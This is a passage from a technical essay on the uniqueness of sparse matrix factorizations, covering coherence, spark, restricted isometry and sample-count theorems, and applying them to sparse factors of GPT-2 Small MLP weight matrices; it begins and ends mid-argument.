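Each of the p − 1 other terms is at most μ|dⱼ| in size, so they can cancel dⱼ only if (p − 1)μ ≥ 1. Any dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

David Donoho and Michael Elad published this bound in 2003, as did Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen.

The bound is exact for some dictionaries, such as the four atoms in three dimensions that point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. Each pair has an absolute cosine of 1/3, so the bound is k < 2. The four atoms add up to zero, so b₁ + b₂ = −b₃ − b₄, and uniqueness fails at k = 2.

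A single pair of similar atoms can make the coherence bound weak. Tropp's *Greed is Good* introduced cumulative coherence, which adds up an atom's largest absolute cosines with other atoms, whereas the simple bound counts the largest cosine repeatedly. By the same argument as before, any 2k atoms are independent if every atom's 2k − 1 largest absolute cosines add up to less than one. Suppose two write vectors have a cosine of 0.9 and all other cosines are at most 0.01 in absolute value. Plain coherence guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, but cumulative coherence guarantees it up to k = 5. Both are computed from the same cosines, so there is little reason to use only μ.

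### What coherence can certify for 3,072 atoms

When there are more atoms than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, and this puts a floor under μ. Let G = BBᵀ be the m-by-m matrix of cosines. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/n, which is also the least possible sum of the squared entries of G. The diagonal accounts for m of this sum. The remaining m(m − 1) entries share at least m²/n − m, and the largest is no smaller than their average:

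μ² ≥ (m − n) / (n(m − 1)).

This is the Welch bound.

Suppose we factor the output projection of a GPT-2 Small MLP block into 3,072 units, which gives 3,072 write vectors in 768 dimensions. Their coherence μ is then at least 0.031, so the bound (1 + 1/μ)/2 is at most 16.5 and can guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 16. The spark is at most 769, because any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are dependent. It reaches 769 when the write vectors are in general position, meaning that any 768 of them are independent, and codes are then unique up to k = 384.

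| Atoms | Dimensions | Lowest possible μ | Largest k that coherence can certify | Largest k in general position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 768 | 0.031 | 16 | 384 |
| 1,536 | 768 | 0.026 | 20 | 384 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.071 | 7 | 50 |

Real dictionaries have higher coherence than the Welch bound. Among 3,072 atoms in random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3.

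The middle row corresponds to the 1,536 units that Yan and colleagues fitted to the input projection. It applies to the transposed reading, where the atoms are the read vectors.

SWD's budgets fall between the two limits. If the codes used the entire budget at 75% sparsity, each of the 3,072 codes would have an average of 192 nonzero entries. Codes with close to that many nonzero entries far exceed the coherence limit, but they would be unique if the other factor were in general position. An average of 16 would require the codes to have at most 49,152 nonzero entries in total, about 2% of the number of entries in W.

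Codes can be unique even when they fail the coherence test. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, which gave μ = 0.424, so the test guaranteed uniqueness only for k = 1. The spark of such a dictionary is 101, so every code with up to 50 nonzero entries is the sparsest for its sample. They then generated samples from random codes, and two standard algorithms both recovered the codes up to k = 26.

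But uniqueness can also fail within the gap. One example has 2,048 atoms in 1,024 dimensions. Half are the coordinate vectors, and half are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1 and whose rows are perpendicular, scaled to length one. The coherence μ is 1/32, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 16. For such pairs of bases, Bruckstein and colleagues give a better condition, k < 1/μ, which extends the guarantee to k = 31. Uniqueness fails at k = 32, because the sum of 32 suitably chosen coordinate vectors is also a combination of 32 Hadamard rows. If the atoms were in general position, uniqueness would hold up to k = 512.

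Sparse write vectors are not necessarily in general position either. If q + 1 units write only to the same q output coordinates, their write vectors are dependent and the spark is at most q + 1. For example, two units that both write only to output 12 give a spark of 2, so even 1-sparse codes are not unique. Looking for such groups takes little computation and gives an upper bound on the spark, while coherence gives a lower bound.

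### Noisy samples and ℓ1 recovery

A high spark does not guarantee that codes are stable when cB only approximates w. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are independent, so all codes are unique, but adding (1, −1) to a code changes the sample by only 0.001. With an error of that size, two very different codes fit equally well. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse representations is unstable in general, and prove that it becomes stable when the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary has favourable structure.

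The restricted isometry property is the quantitative version of the spark condition. For each k, the constant δₖ is the smallest number such that

(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖cB‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

for every k-sparse c. A small δₖ means that any k atoms are nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length, so B roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. If δ₂ₖ is below one, no nonzero 2k-sparse code gives a zero sample, and the spark must be greater than 2k.

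The gain is a bound on how far apart two codes can be. If c and c′ are both k-sparse and both reproduce w with an error of at most ε, then (c − c′)B has length at most 2ε, and therefore

‖c − c′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ).

For unit-length atoms, δ₂ₖ is at most (2k − 1)μ, and substituting this gives the coherence version of the bound that Bruckstein and colleagues state. The bound weakens quickly as k nears the limit. With 3,072 atoms whose coherence meets the Welch bound, two codes can differ by at most 2.7ε when k = 8 and 11.3ε when k = 16.

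Codes that are close together can still have different supports, since a small entry may be zero in one and nonzero in the other. The result Bruckstein and colleagues quote for recovering the correct support therefore also requires the smallest nonzero entry to be large enough compared with the error. Having the correct support matters when each nonzero entry stands for a connection in a circuit.

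Restricted isometry also helps us find the codes. Searching for the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Among the codes c that satisfy cB = w, ℓ1 minimization looks for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, rather than the one with the fewest nonzero entries. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Unlike the count of nonzero entries, the sum changes when we rescale an atom, so we should first scale every atom to length one.

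Under the coherence condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, Bruckstein and colleagues prove that ℓ1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit both return the sparsest code. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that best fits what remains of the sample. *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* replaces coherence with the condition δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Under this condition, even if a code has many small entries, the recovery error is at most a constant times the total size of the entries outside the k largest. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, by Cai, Wang and Xu, gives a different sufficient condition, δₖ < 0.307. This condition can't be relaxed much, because they also construct a case with δₖ = (k − 1)/(2k − 1) in which recovery is impossible for some k-sparse codes. At k = 2 this is 1/3, the same value as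 for the four tetrahedron atoms.

These conditions are hard to check for a particular B. Computing δ₂ₖ directly means examining every set of 2k atoms, and bounding it through μ gives the same limit of 16 as before. Random Gaussian dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry with high probability for much larger k, but a solver's write vectors are not a random sample. It is easier to show that a dictionary fails the condition. For two atoms of length one, δ₂ equals the absolute cosine between them, and δ₂ₖ is never smaller than δ₂, so a single pair of write vectors with an absolute cosine above 0.414 means that the √2 − 1 guarantee does not apply for any k. As with coherence, this doesn't show that recovery fails. In the experiment with 200 random atoms, μ was above 0.414, but both kinds of algorithm still gave stable results up to about k = 15 when the researchers added noise a tenth as long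 as the sample.

SWD's solver uses hard thresholding instead of ℓ1 minimization, so none of these recovery theorems covers it. ℓ1 minimization can still be used to check its output, by solving the linear program with B fixed and each row of the product AB as the sample. If the solution has fewer nonzero entries than the corresponding row of A, then A is not the sparsest match for its write vectors. If the solution is the same row, that is encouraging, but it isn't a proof without one of the conditions above.

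### The complete case

SWD normally avoids this whole problem, since the B it fits to the GPT-2 output projection is square. If B is invertible and W = AB, then

A = WB⁻¹,

and the codes are unique however dense they are. Hillar and Sommer note that almost every square matrix meets the spark condition in this trivial way. The same holds with fewer atoms than dimensions, as long as they are linearly independent. The check is then a rank computation, and coherence is irrelevant to it. Two write vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are as good as two perpendicular ones if the samples are exact.

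The rank of B is still worth computing, because a sparse square matrix can be singular, for example when a single idle unit has a zero write vector. The smallest singular value of B, σ, is also worth computing, because two codes that both reproduce a row to within ε differ by at most 2ε/σ. This plays the role of the restricted isometry bound, and σ is easy to calculate, unlike δ₂ₖ. When AB only approximates W, the formula applies to AB, giving A = (AB)B⁻¹, while WB⁻¹ will usually be dense.

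Because B determines A, only the uniqueness of B remains to be checked, and neither coherence nor restricted isometry measures it. Yan and colleagues' control uses a random orthogonal B, whose units are arbitrary, yet its coherence μ is 0 and its restricted isometry constant δₖ is 0 for every k, the best possible values.

The codes in that control are dense, but even incoherence and sparsity together don't guarantee that the units are unique. I·Q and Q·I are two of the sparsest factorizations of the 45-degree rotation matrix Q. Both have perpendicular write vectors, but their units are different. Incoherence can show only that the write vectors determine the read vectors. Whether W determines the write vectors depends on how many rows W has and how varied their codes are.

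## Checking both factors: how many rows of the weight matrix are needed

Suppose we know that the rows of W have k-sparse codes but do not know the write vectors. A row whose code uses only units 1 and 2 lies in the plane spanned by b₁ and b₂. A second row with the same support usually points in another direction in that plane, so the two rows determine the plane. If two more rows determine the plane of b₁ and b₃, the two planes meet in a line, which gives b₁ up to scale. However, we do not know which rows share a support, and another factorization may group them differently. The theorems below guarantee uniqueness when W has enough rows, with enough variety, to rule out every other grouping.

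### From single atoms to spans

Hillar and Sommer start with the case k = 1. Suppose that no two write vectors are parallel, which is the spark condition for k = 1, and that W has m rows, one for each write vector. Take any other factorization with m units and 1-sparse codes, and call its write vectors b′₁, …, b′ₘ. Each old write vector is now a multiple of a single new one:

bᵢ = cᵢb′_π(i),

where π(i) is the new unit that row i uses. The number cᵢ is not zero, because bᵢ is not zero. Two different old units cannot use the same new unit, because their write vectors would then be parallel. So π pairs the old units with the new ones, and the write vectors differ only in order and scale. For k = 1, m rows are enough.

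For larger k, let C(m,k) be the number of ways to choose k units from m. Suppose k·C(m,k) rows have the same support S and every k of them are linearly independent. In a rival factorization with k-sparse codes, each of these rows has one of C(m,k) possible supports. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of the rows share a support S′. Those k rows span the k-dimensional span of the old atoms in S. They also lie in the span of the new atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two spans are equal.

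If this holds for every support, a lemma by Hillar and Sommer shows that the two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. They illustrate the lemma with three units and k = 2:

| Plane of the old atoms | Same plane in the rival factorization |
|---|---|
| b₁ and b₂ | b′₂ and b′₃ |
| b₁ and b₃ | b′₁ and b′₂ |
| b₂ and b₃ | b′₁ and b′₃ |

The planes in the top two rows meet in one line. Both b₁ and b′₂ lie on that line, so they are parallel. In the same way, b₂ is parallel to b′₃ and b₃ to b′₁. For larger k, intersecting the spans of k atoms gives matching spans of k − 1 atoms, and repeating this step eventually matches single atoms. This works because, under the spark condition, two spans of old atoms intersect only in the span of the atoms they share.

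This argument uses k·C(m,k) rows on each of C(m,k) supports, or k·C(m,k)² in total. Hillar and Sommer need only (k+1)·C(m,k) when the nonzero code entries are random, because then, with probability one, any k + 1 linearly dependent rows all have the same old support. Suppose W has k + 1 rows for each support. In a rival factorization, rows with the same new support lie in a k-dimensional space, so any k + 1 of them are dependent and must have the same old support. Each new support therefore holds at most k + 1 rows. Since there are (k+1)·C(m,k) rows and only C(m,k) new supports, each new support must hold exactly the k + 1 rows of one old support, and the spans match as before.

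Both counts assume that every support occurs often enough. If supports are random as well, Hillar and Sommer give (k+1)/β times C(m,k) as the number of rows needed for a failure probability of β. That is too few when there are many supports. With m = 768, k = 2 and β = 1/2, the formula gives an average of six rows per support, and about 730 of the 294,528 supports would not occur.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had already reached the count (k+1)·C(m,k) in 2006, but they also made assumptions about the rival factorization. Hillar and Sommer list these assumptions. The rival dictionary had to satisfy the spark condition, and every rival code had to have exactly k nonzero entries. Each possible support had to occur at least k + 1 times in the rival too. Any k + 1 rival codes with the same support had to span k dimensions, and any k + 1 with different supports had to span k + 1. Hillar and Sommer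 dropped all of these and require only that the rival has m atoms and k-sparse codes. This change matters when judging a solver's output, because a second run could return a factorization that breaks any of the older conditions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, also object that the 2006 result comes close to assuming uniqueness, because it excludes degenerate groups of samples that could make a rival dictionary possible.

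### The general counts for a GPT-2 matrix

None of the papers on sample counts covers the output projection of a GPT-2 Small MLP block, but we can put its 3,072 rows and SWD's usual 768 units into their formulas.

| k | Possible supports | Random values, (k+1)·C(m,k) | Any spark-condition dictionary, k·C(m,k)² | Later count by Garfinkle and Hillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 294,528 | 883,584 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
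| 3 | 75,202,816 | 300,811,264 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

Even for k = 2, the smallest count is 288 times the number of rows in the matrix.

Garfinkle and Hillar obtained the last column, m(k−1)·C(m,k) + m, by showing that most supports need not occur. It is enough for every unit to belong to the same number of supports and for no two units to belong to exactly the same supports. For example, we can arrange the units in a circle and use only the m runs of k neighbouring units. Each of these supports still needs more than (k−1)·C(m,k) rows, because the rival factorization may use any support.

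SWD's codes use many more units than this, an average of 144 at 75% sparsity. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 144 units from 768, so it is quite possible that no two of the 3,072 rows have the same support, in which case the arguments above would not apply.

When there are as many units as rows, no theorem about the codes alone can guarantee uniqueness, because the trivial factorization W = I·W satisfies any limit on the length of a code. This rules out a guarantee for 3,072 units in the MLP output projection and for 768 units in a 768-by-768 attention output projection of GPT-2 Small. Transposing the MLP output projection doesn't help, since that leaves 768 rows for 768 units.

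### Random codes and a complete dictionary

Far fewer rows are needed when the write vectors are linearly independent, as they usually are with SWD's 768 units. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) allows B to be any invertible matrix but assumes that A is random. Each entry of A is nonzero with probability θ, independently of the others, and the nonzero values come from a symmetric distribution without heavy tails. Let n be the number of units, which here equals the number of dimensions. If θ is between 1/n and 1/C, more than C·n·log n rows make the factorization essentially unique with high probability, where C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

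Their theorem excludes rivals whose read vectors each have at most as many nonzero entries as the densest read vector in A. It therefore limits the number of connections per unit, whereas Hillar and Sommer limit the number of units per row.

Since B is invertible, the read vectors span the column space of W. A rival's read vectors must span the same space, so each is a combination of the original ones. With N rows, a read vector has about θN nonzero entries, and with high probability none has more than (10/9)θN. For any two read vectors, at least one is nonzero in about (2θ − θ²)N rows, and random values rarely cancel. Spielman and colleagues prove that every combination of two or more read vectors probably has more than (11/9)θN nonzero entries, which is too many for a rival read vector. Each rival read vector is therefore a multiple of one original read vector.

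For n = 768, n·log n is about 5,100. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 rows, which would be too few even if C were 1, and the published proof needs a much larger constant. One of its lemmas applies only when there are more than 200 rows for each read vector in a combination, or more than 153,600 rows for combinations of all 768. Another lemma assumes that θ is below 1/4, but an average SWD code at 50% sparsity uses 44% of the units.

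The count n·log n can't be lowered for the sparsest codes, because uniqueness requires every unit to appear in at least one row. With random supports, this takes about (1/θ)·log n rows, which equals n·log n when θ = 1/n. But for codes with 144 of 768 units, this condition requires only about 35 rows, so it doesn't settle whether 3,072 are enough.

### Finding the sparse read vectors

Spielman and colleagues also give an algorithm, ER-SpUD, that finds the read vectors by solving linear programs. When B is invertible, every read vector has the form Wx for some column vector x. ER-SpUD minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Wx, subject to rx = 1, where r is one row of W or the sum of two rows. The constraint excludes x = 0 and favours the unit with the largest coefficient in the code of r. The algorithm repeats this with other choices of r, then picks the sparsest linearly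 independent candidates.

ER-SpUD needs sparser codes than the uniqueness theorem does. Its guarantee covers codes with up to about √n nonzero entries on average and requires about n²·log² n rows. For n = 768, that is 28 entries and 26 million rows, ignoring constant factors. Spielman and colleagues also prove that the method fails with high probability once codes average more than about √(n·log n) nonzero entries, which is 71 for n = 768, again ignoring constant factors. SWD's codes at 75% and 50% sparsity have more nonzero entries than that on average.

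Trying every pair of rows, instead of pairing each row only once, reduces the number of rows needed to order n·log n. Błasiok and Nelson (2016) show this in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, as does Adamczak (2016) in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*. The change was necessary, because Błasiok and Nelson also prove that the original pairing needs about n^1.99 rows when the nonzero values are all ±1. But both papers keep the limit of about √n nonzero entries per code. Adamczak reports that a different algorithm, by Sun, Qu and Wright, allows up to half of the entries to be nonzero if their values are Gaussian. Simulations suggest that this algorithm needs more rows, at least order n²·log n, which would be about 3.9 million here.

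Spielman and colleagues ran simulations with 10 to 60 atoms, codes with 1 to 10 nonzero entries, and 5n·log n samples, where n is the number of atoms. Their best variant recovered the factors in almost every case, except with 10 atoms and codes with 6 or more nonzero entries. These tests had about 12 to 20 samples per atom, compared with 4 in the GPT-2 matrix.

There is also a local result for codes with more nonzero entries. *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) shows that, with random codes and order n·log n samples, the original dictionary is a local minimum of the total absolute size of the codes, even when the codes have up to order 1/μ² nonzero entries on average. Here μ is the mutual coherence, so a coherence of 0.1 would allow order 100 nonzero entries. No dictionary close to the original gives a smaller total, but a very different one could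 still do as well.

### Fixed codes and hyperplanes

Cohen and Gillis do not assume that the codes are random. Suppose the m write vectors are linearly independent, and let Fⱼ be the span of all of them except bⱼ. Fⱼ has dimension m − 1, one less than the row space of W, so it is a hyperplane in that space. A row of W lies in Fⱼ exactly when its code does not use unit j, so a row with a k-sparse code lies in at least m − k of the m hyperplanes. The hyperplanes also determine the write vectors up to scale, because all the hyperplanes except Fⱼ intersect in the line spanned by bⱼ.

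To show that the data determine Fⱼ, take a set of rows in Fⱼ such that any m − 1 of them are linearly independent. Suppose that Fⱼ is not one of the rival's hyperplanes. Then:

- A rival hyperplane contains at most m − 2 of these rows, because m − 1 of them would span Fⱼ.
- The m rival hyperplanes therefore contain at most m(m − 2) of them, counting a row once for each hyperplane it lies in.
- Each row lies in at least m − k rival hyperplanes, because its rival code is also k-sparse.

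So the set has at most m(m − 2)/(m − k) rows. If there are more rows than this for every j, the rival has the same hyperplanes and therefore the same write vectors. One row can be used for several hyperplanes, which reduces the total number of rows needed to order m³/(m − k)².

A small example shows how uniqueness can fail just below this limit. Let W have three columns and these nine rows:

| First entry zero | Second entry zero | Third entry zero |
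|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (0, 2, −1) | (4, 0, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| (0, 3, −1) | (9, 0, −1) | (3, −1, 0) |

Every row has a 2-sparse code if the write vectors are the three coordinate vectors, but also if they are (6, −5, 1), (3, −4, 1) and (2, −3, 1). For example, (0, 1, −1) is 2·(3, −4, 1) − 3·(2, −3, 1). Each plane spanned by two coordinate vectors contains three rows, while the theorem requires four. Cohen and Gillis use an example of this kind to refute the 2005 claim by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki that three rows per plane are enough.

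Adding the row (0, 4, −1) makes the factorization unique. Four rows now have a zero first entry. Each of a rival factorization's three planes can contain only one of these rows unless it is the plane where the first entry is zero, so one of the three must be that plane. The other two planes cannot cover the three rows with a zero second entry if each contains only one, so one of them must be the plane where the second entry is zero. The last plane then has to contain all the rows with a zero third entry. A second theorem by Cohen and Gillis generalizes this reasoning, and it needs fewer rows because each hyperplane identified makes the next one easier to identify.

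In higher dimensions, uniqueness can fail even with a huge number of rows. For k = m − 1, Cohen and Gillis construct matrices with m³ − 2m² rows and two different factorizations. For m = 768, that is about 452 million rows. In their construction, every row lies exactly where a hyperplane from one factorization meets a hyperplane from the other, which would almost never happen by chance. They note that with three random rows on each of three planes, the factorization is almost always unique.

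### The hyperplane count for 768 units

The GPT-2 matrix appears to have enough rows for this theorem. The formula m³/(m − k)² gives about 1,200 rows at k = 154, a fifth of the units, and about 2,130 at k = 307, two fifths. With the exact constants included, the required number stays below the matrix's 3,072 rows for k up to 384, half of the units.

But requiring any m − 1 of the chosen rows to be independent is very strict. Rows that use neither unit i nor unit j lie in a space of m − 2 dimensions, so the set chosen for Fⱼ contains at most m − 2 rows that also avoid unit i. Each row in the set avoids at least m − k − 1 units besides j. Counting these zeros by row and then by unit shows that the set has at most (m − 1)(m − 2)/(m − k − 1) rows, which is hardly more than the theorem requires.

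| Largest number of units in a code, k | Rows the theorem needs for each hyperplane | Most rows that its independence condition allows | Minimum rows in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 818 | 817 | 873 |
| 144 | 943 | 943 | 1,161 |
| 154 | 959 | 958 | 1,200 |
| 307 | 1,277 | 1,277 | 2,128 |
| 336 | 1,362 | 1,363 | 2,422 |
| 384 | 1,533 | 1,534 | 3,066 |

At k = 48 and k = 154, no matrix with 768 units can satisfy the theorem. At the other values, the zeros in the chosen rows would have to be spread almost perfectly evenly over the units. The second theorem has the same requirement for the first hyperplane, so it doesn't avoid the problem. The order m³/(m − k)² describes how the number of rows grows with the length of the codes, but a factorization of the GPT-2 matrix is very unlikely to pass the test.

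### What trained rows and a total budget change

In all these theorems except that of Spielman and colleagues, k is the largest number of units that any row's code uses. Yan and colleagues use a total budget, which does not cap k. If a single row used 767 of the 768 units, k would be 767, and the theorem of Cohen and Gillis would need 588,289 rows for each hyperplane. Leaving out the long rows would not fix this, because the theorem excludes only rival factorizations whose codes all stay within k, and a total budget also permits rivals that are denser in some rows and sparser in others.

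There is also no reason to expect trained rows to be spread over the supports as the theorems require. Each row of the output projection belongs to a neuron, and neurons with similar functions may well use similar sets of units. SWD's solver keeps the largest entries in a factor, so neurons with large weights or large typical activations probably get codes with more nonzero entries. Some units may appear in most rows and others in very few. Spielman and colleagues assume that all the zeros are independent and equally likely, which would rule out such patterns.

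These counts are sufficient conditions, so a factorization that misses one may still be unique. The proofs allow for the worst way a rival factorization could group the rows, even if that grouping would need an exact coincidence. Hillar and Sommer point to experiments that needed less data than their bounds require. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with small sets of supports, the probability that the pigeonhole step worked approached one quickly, after a small fraction of the number of samples that guarantees it. They describe the number of samples necessary as an open problem.

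### An early application to network weights

Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Provable Methods for Training Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, used the result of Spielman and colleagues to recover a network's sparse first-layer weights from its inputs and labels. They consider a network in which an input x passes through a weight matrix V, a nonlinear function of each hidden neuron, and a second layer that predicts the label y. The method has three steps:

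1. Estimate the score function of the inputs, which is the gradient of log p(x), where p is their probability density.
2. Average the product of the label and the score over the data. By Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, the result is minus the average derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product HV, where H depends on the later layer and the slopes of the nonlinear functions.
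3. Look for the sparsest vectors in the row space of HV. If H has full column rank and V is sparse enough, these are the rows of V up to scale.

In the last step, a hidden neuron takes the place of a unit, its input weights are the read vector, and each input coordinate is a sample. Sedghi and Anandkumar assume that the nonzero weights have random positions and Gaussian values, and that each input connects to at most about √q of the q hidden neurons. They also require at least on the order of q·log⁴ q input coordinates. This bound comes from Luh and Vu's analysis of ER-SpUD. Błasiok and Nelson later found errors in that analysis but thought it could be repaired for Gaussian values.

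Sedghi and Anandkumar assume that the network has sparse weights and ask whether those weights can be recovered from data, whereas SWD looks for sparse factors of a dense matrix that may have none. Their method also has trouble beyond the first layer. For H to have full column rank, the intermediate weight matrices should be square, but recovering one of them would require it to have many more columns than rows. They leave this problem open. The full-rank condition also requires at least as many labels as hidden neurons.

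### A check on a particular matrix A

Sedghi and Anandkumar also quote a condition from 2012 work on topic models that does not require random supports. In terms of units, any set of two or more units must together read from at least as many inputs as the number of units in the set plus the largest number of inputs that any single unit reads. With SWD, this can fail just because some units are much smaller than others, since two small units can together read from fewer inputs than one large unit.

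We can adapt the condition to a total budget by comparing each unit only with the units that a rival might mix into it. Suppose that the rows of B are independent, that A uses all of its own budget, and that the following holds for every unit i and every nonempty set T of other units:

**The units in T together read from at least |T| + 1 inputs that unit i does not read,**

where |T| is the number of units in T. Then AB has no other factorization within the budget for A, up to order and scale, unless the nonzero values of A happen to satisfy some exact algebraic relation.

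To see why, suppose a rival read vector combines aᵢ with the read vectors of all the units in T. Apart from overall scale, the combination has |T| free coefficients, so it can cancel at most |T| entries unless the values coincide in some special way. The units in T add at least |T| + 1 new nonzero entries, so the result has more nonzero entries than aᵢ. Because the matrix that mixes the old read vectors into the rival ones is invertible, we can pair each rival read vector with a different old one that contributes to it. No rival read vector is sparser than its partner, and any that mixes several units is denser, so a rival with even one such mixture exceeds the budget.

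There are too many sets T to check one by one, but a standard algorithm for bipartite matching can check the condition for each unit. Checking only the single-unit sets already catches some common problems. If T is a single unit, that unit must read at least two inputs that unit i does not, so the condition fails when one unit's inputs are all read by another. It also fails when a unit is idle and has an empty read vector, or when a unit reads more than 2,304 of the 3,072 neurons. In the last case, we can combine all 768 read vectors so that 767 entries cancel, which leaves at most 2,305 nonzero entries, no more than that unit has.

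SWD's average units are well within these limits. At 75% sparsity, an average unit reads 576 neurons and leaves 2,496 unread. If supports were random, another average unit would read about 468 of those unread neurons, and the condition requires only two. At 50% sparsity, that number is about 756. So 3,072 rows could well be enough to determine the units of AB, even though the general counts require far more. Whether they are enough for a given factorization depends on its actual supports, especially those of its smallest and largest units. A factorization that fails the check may still be unique if B is sparse, because a rival factorization that mixes the read vectors must also mix the write vectors, which may make some of their zeros nonzero.

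## Checking the pattern of zeros when both factors are sparse

The theorems on sample counts use only the zeros in the codes and allow the write vectors to be dense. But three quarters of the entries in the square factor that SWD fits are also zero, and a rival factorization has to be just as sparse in that factor. Zheng and colleagues developed a framework that uses the zeros in both factors.

The framework starts from a list of allowed patterns, each specifying where A and B may have nonzero entries. For a budget of K nonzero entries, the list contains every pattern with at most K positions. Limiting the number of nonzero entries in each row or column gives a shorter list, and the strictest rule allows only one pattern.

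### Units as rectangles

Zheng and colleagues replace the pair (A, B) with the rank-one matrices aᵢbᵢ, which add up to W. If unit i may read only certain inputs and write only to certain outputs, aᵢbᵢ can be nonzero only where the corresponding rows and columns of W intersect. We call this block the unit's rectangle, although its rows and columns need not be adjacent. Each entry of W is the sum of the contributions from the units whose rectangles cover it.

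Their main theorem is that A and B are essentially unique exactly when W can be written in only one way, ignoring order, as a sum of rank-one matrices that fit an allowed set of rectangles. This holds for any list of patterns that treats all units alike, except in degenerate cases where uniqueness already fails because a unit is idle or is missing its read or write vector.

Rescaling no longer matters in this form. The remaining constraints are one linear equation for each entry of W and the requirement that each unit's matrix has rank one.

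### Forced positions and forced values

Zheng and colleagues then divide the problem in two. The sum is unique exactly when it passes both of these checks:

- **Positions.** Every allowed pattern that can reproduce W has room for the present units, in some order.
- **Values.** Within any allowed pattern that has room for the present units, no other values give W.

If a factorization uses its whole budget, only its own pattern has room for it, so the check on values involves a single pattern.

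The matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) shows how each check can fail. With a budget of five nonzero entries, W can be factored as W·I, which has two units whose rectangles are the top left entry and the right column. These rectangles don't overlap, so W determines the values. But I·W also fits the budget, and its rectangles are the top row and the bottom right entry, so W doesn't determine the positions. With a budget of six, both factors can be upper triangular. That single pattern allows the whole family of factorizations with different values of t, so W doesn't determine the values either.

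The check on positions is harder because the number of allowed patterns is usually enormous. Zheng and colleagues give a sufficient condition for passing it, which is that every allowed factorization of W has non-overlapping rectangles and there is only one allowed way to divide the nonzero entries of W into blocks of rank at most one.

### When a fixed pattern determines the values

One of their examples has two inputs, three outputs and two units. Both units read both inputs, but unit 1 writes to outputs 1 and 2, while unit 2 writes to outputs 2 and 3. The first and third columns of W each come from a single unit, so they give the two read vectors up to scale. Only the second column has to be divided between the units.

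Suppose the outer columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the middle column is (5, 5). If the units contribute x times (1, 2) and y times (3, 1), then

x + 3y = 5 and 2x + y = 5.

The only solution is x = 2 and y = 1, so the write vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the outer columns were instead (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the middle column were (4, 8), both equations would reduce to x + 2y = 4, which has infinitely many solutions, such as x = 2 and y = 1, or x = 4 and y = 0. The values are unique only if the read vectors are not parallel.

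Zheng and colleagues prove necessary conditions that extend this to any fixed pattern. They amount to the following:

- For every output, the read vectors of all the units that may write to it are linearly independent.
- For every input, the write vectors of all the units that may read it are linearly independent.

As with the spark condition, if the read vectors were linearly dependent, we could hold them fixed and change the write weights at an output without changing that output's column of W. The same argument gives the condition on inputs.

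These conditions are necessary for uniqueness. They are also sufficient in the two-unit example, but not in general. The upper triangular pattern satisfies them at W·I, where the read vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the write vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet it allows a factorization for every t. The conditions don't detect this because each is checked with one factor held fixed, while changing t changes both factors.

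Even when a pattern forces the values, a rival can put its zeros elsewhere. The matrix with middle column (5, 5) is also equal to

[[2.5, −1.5], [2.5, −0.5]] · [[1, 2, 0], [1, 0, −2]].

This factorization has eight nonzero entries, as many as the original. Both factorizations have a unit with write vector (1, 2, 0), but its read vector is (1, 2) in one and (2.5, 2.5) in the other. So finding the same write vector twice does not mean we have found the same unit.

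### Filling in the shared entries

Zheng and colleagues also give a procedure that can prove the values are unique for a fixed pattern. It starts from the entries of W that only one unit covers, then determines how the units divide the remaining entries. They demonstrate it with three overlapping units on the matrix with rows (0, 1, 2, 0), (1, 2, 2, 0), (2, 6, 5, 6) and (3, 5, 2, 4).

| Unit | Reads inputs | Writes to outputs | Entries that it alone covers |
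|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) |

The procedure alternates between two operations. Within a unit, any two-by-two block has rank at most one, so three known entries determine the fourth, provided that the entry diagonally opposite it is not zero. Between units, if we know all but one of the contributions to an entry of W, subtraction gives the last one. Here it takes four steps:

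1. Unit 2 contributes 1 and 2 to row 1 and 2 to entry (2, 3), so it must contribute 1 · 2/2 = 1 to entry (2, 2). In the same way, unit 3 contributes 6 · 2/4 = 3 to entry (3, 3).
2. Entry (2, 2) of W is 2, so unit 1 contributes the remaining 1. Entry (3, 3) is 5, so unit 2 contributes 2.
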